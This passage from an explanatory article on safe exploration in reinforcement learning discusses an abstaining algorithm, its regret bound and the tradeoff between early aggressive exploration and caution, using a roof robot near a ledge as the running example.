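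Their algorithm abstains whenever the distance is greater than about ln T, where T is the number of rounds (for 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.2). At smaller distances, where a mistake does limited harm, it divides the situations into small groups and commits in each group until the results show that committing is harmful.

The regret bound grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations. But if ten numbers describe each situation, the main term grows roughly as T^(11/12), which is almost as fast as T. The agent must also know how quickly the reward can change. Finally, abstaining must always be safe, as it usually is for the roof robot, which can stop and wait, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

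### When each side is right

The argument for early aggressive exploration would be strong if there were a net below the ledge and nobody knew a safe route. A fall would delay the robot, but each fall would help it avoid later ones. The robot would also need to know which action caused the fall and run long enough to benefit from what it learned.

Without a net, the robot should start from a policy or region known to be safe, or stop and wait for help. Caution is also the better choice when the run is short, or when a known safe policy has enough slack for the robot to learn without violations. If the robot has no safe option, caution can't protect it, so the designer should first collect data in a simulator or put up a net.

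The same robot can experiment freely in the middle of the roof from the first day and stay cautious near the ledge.
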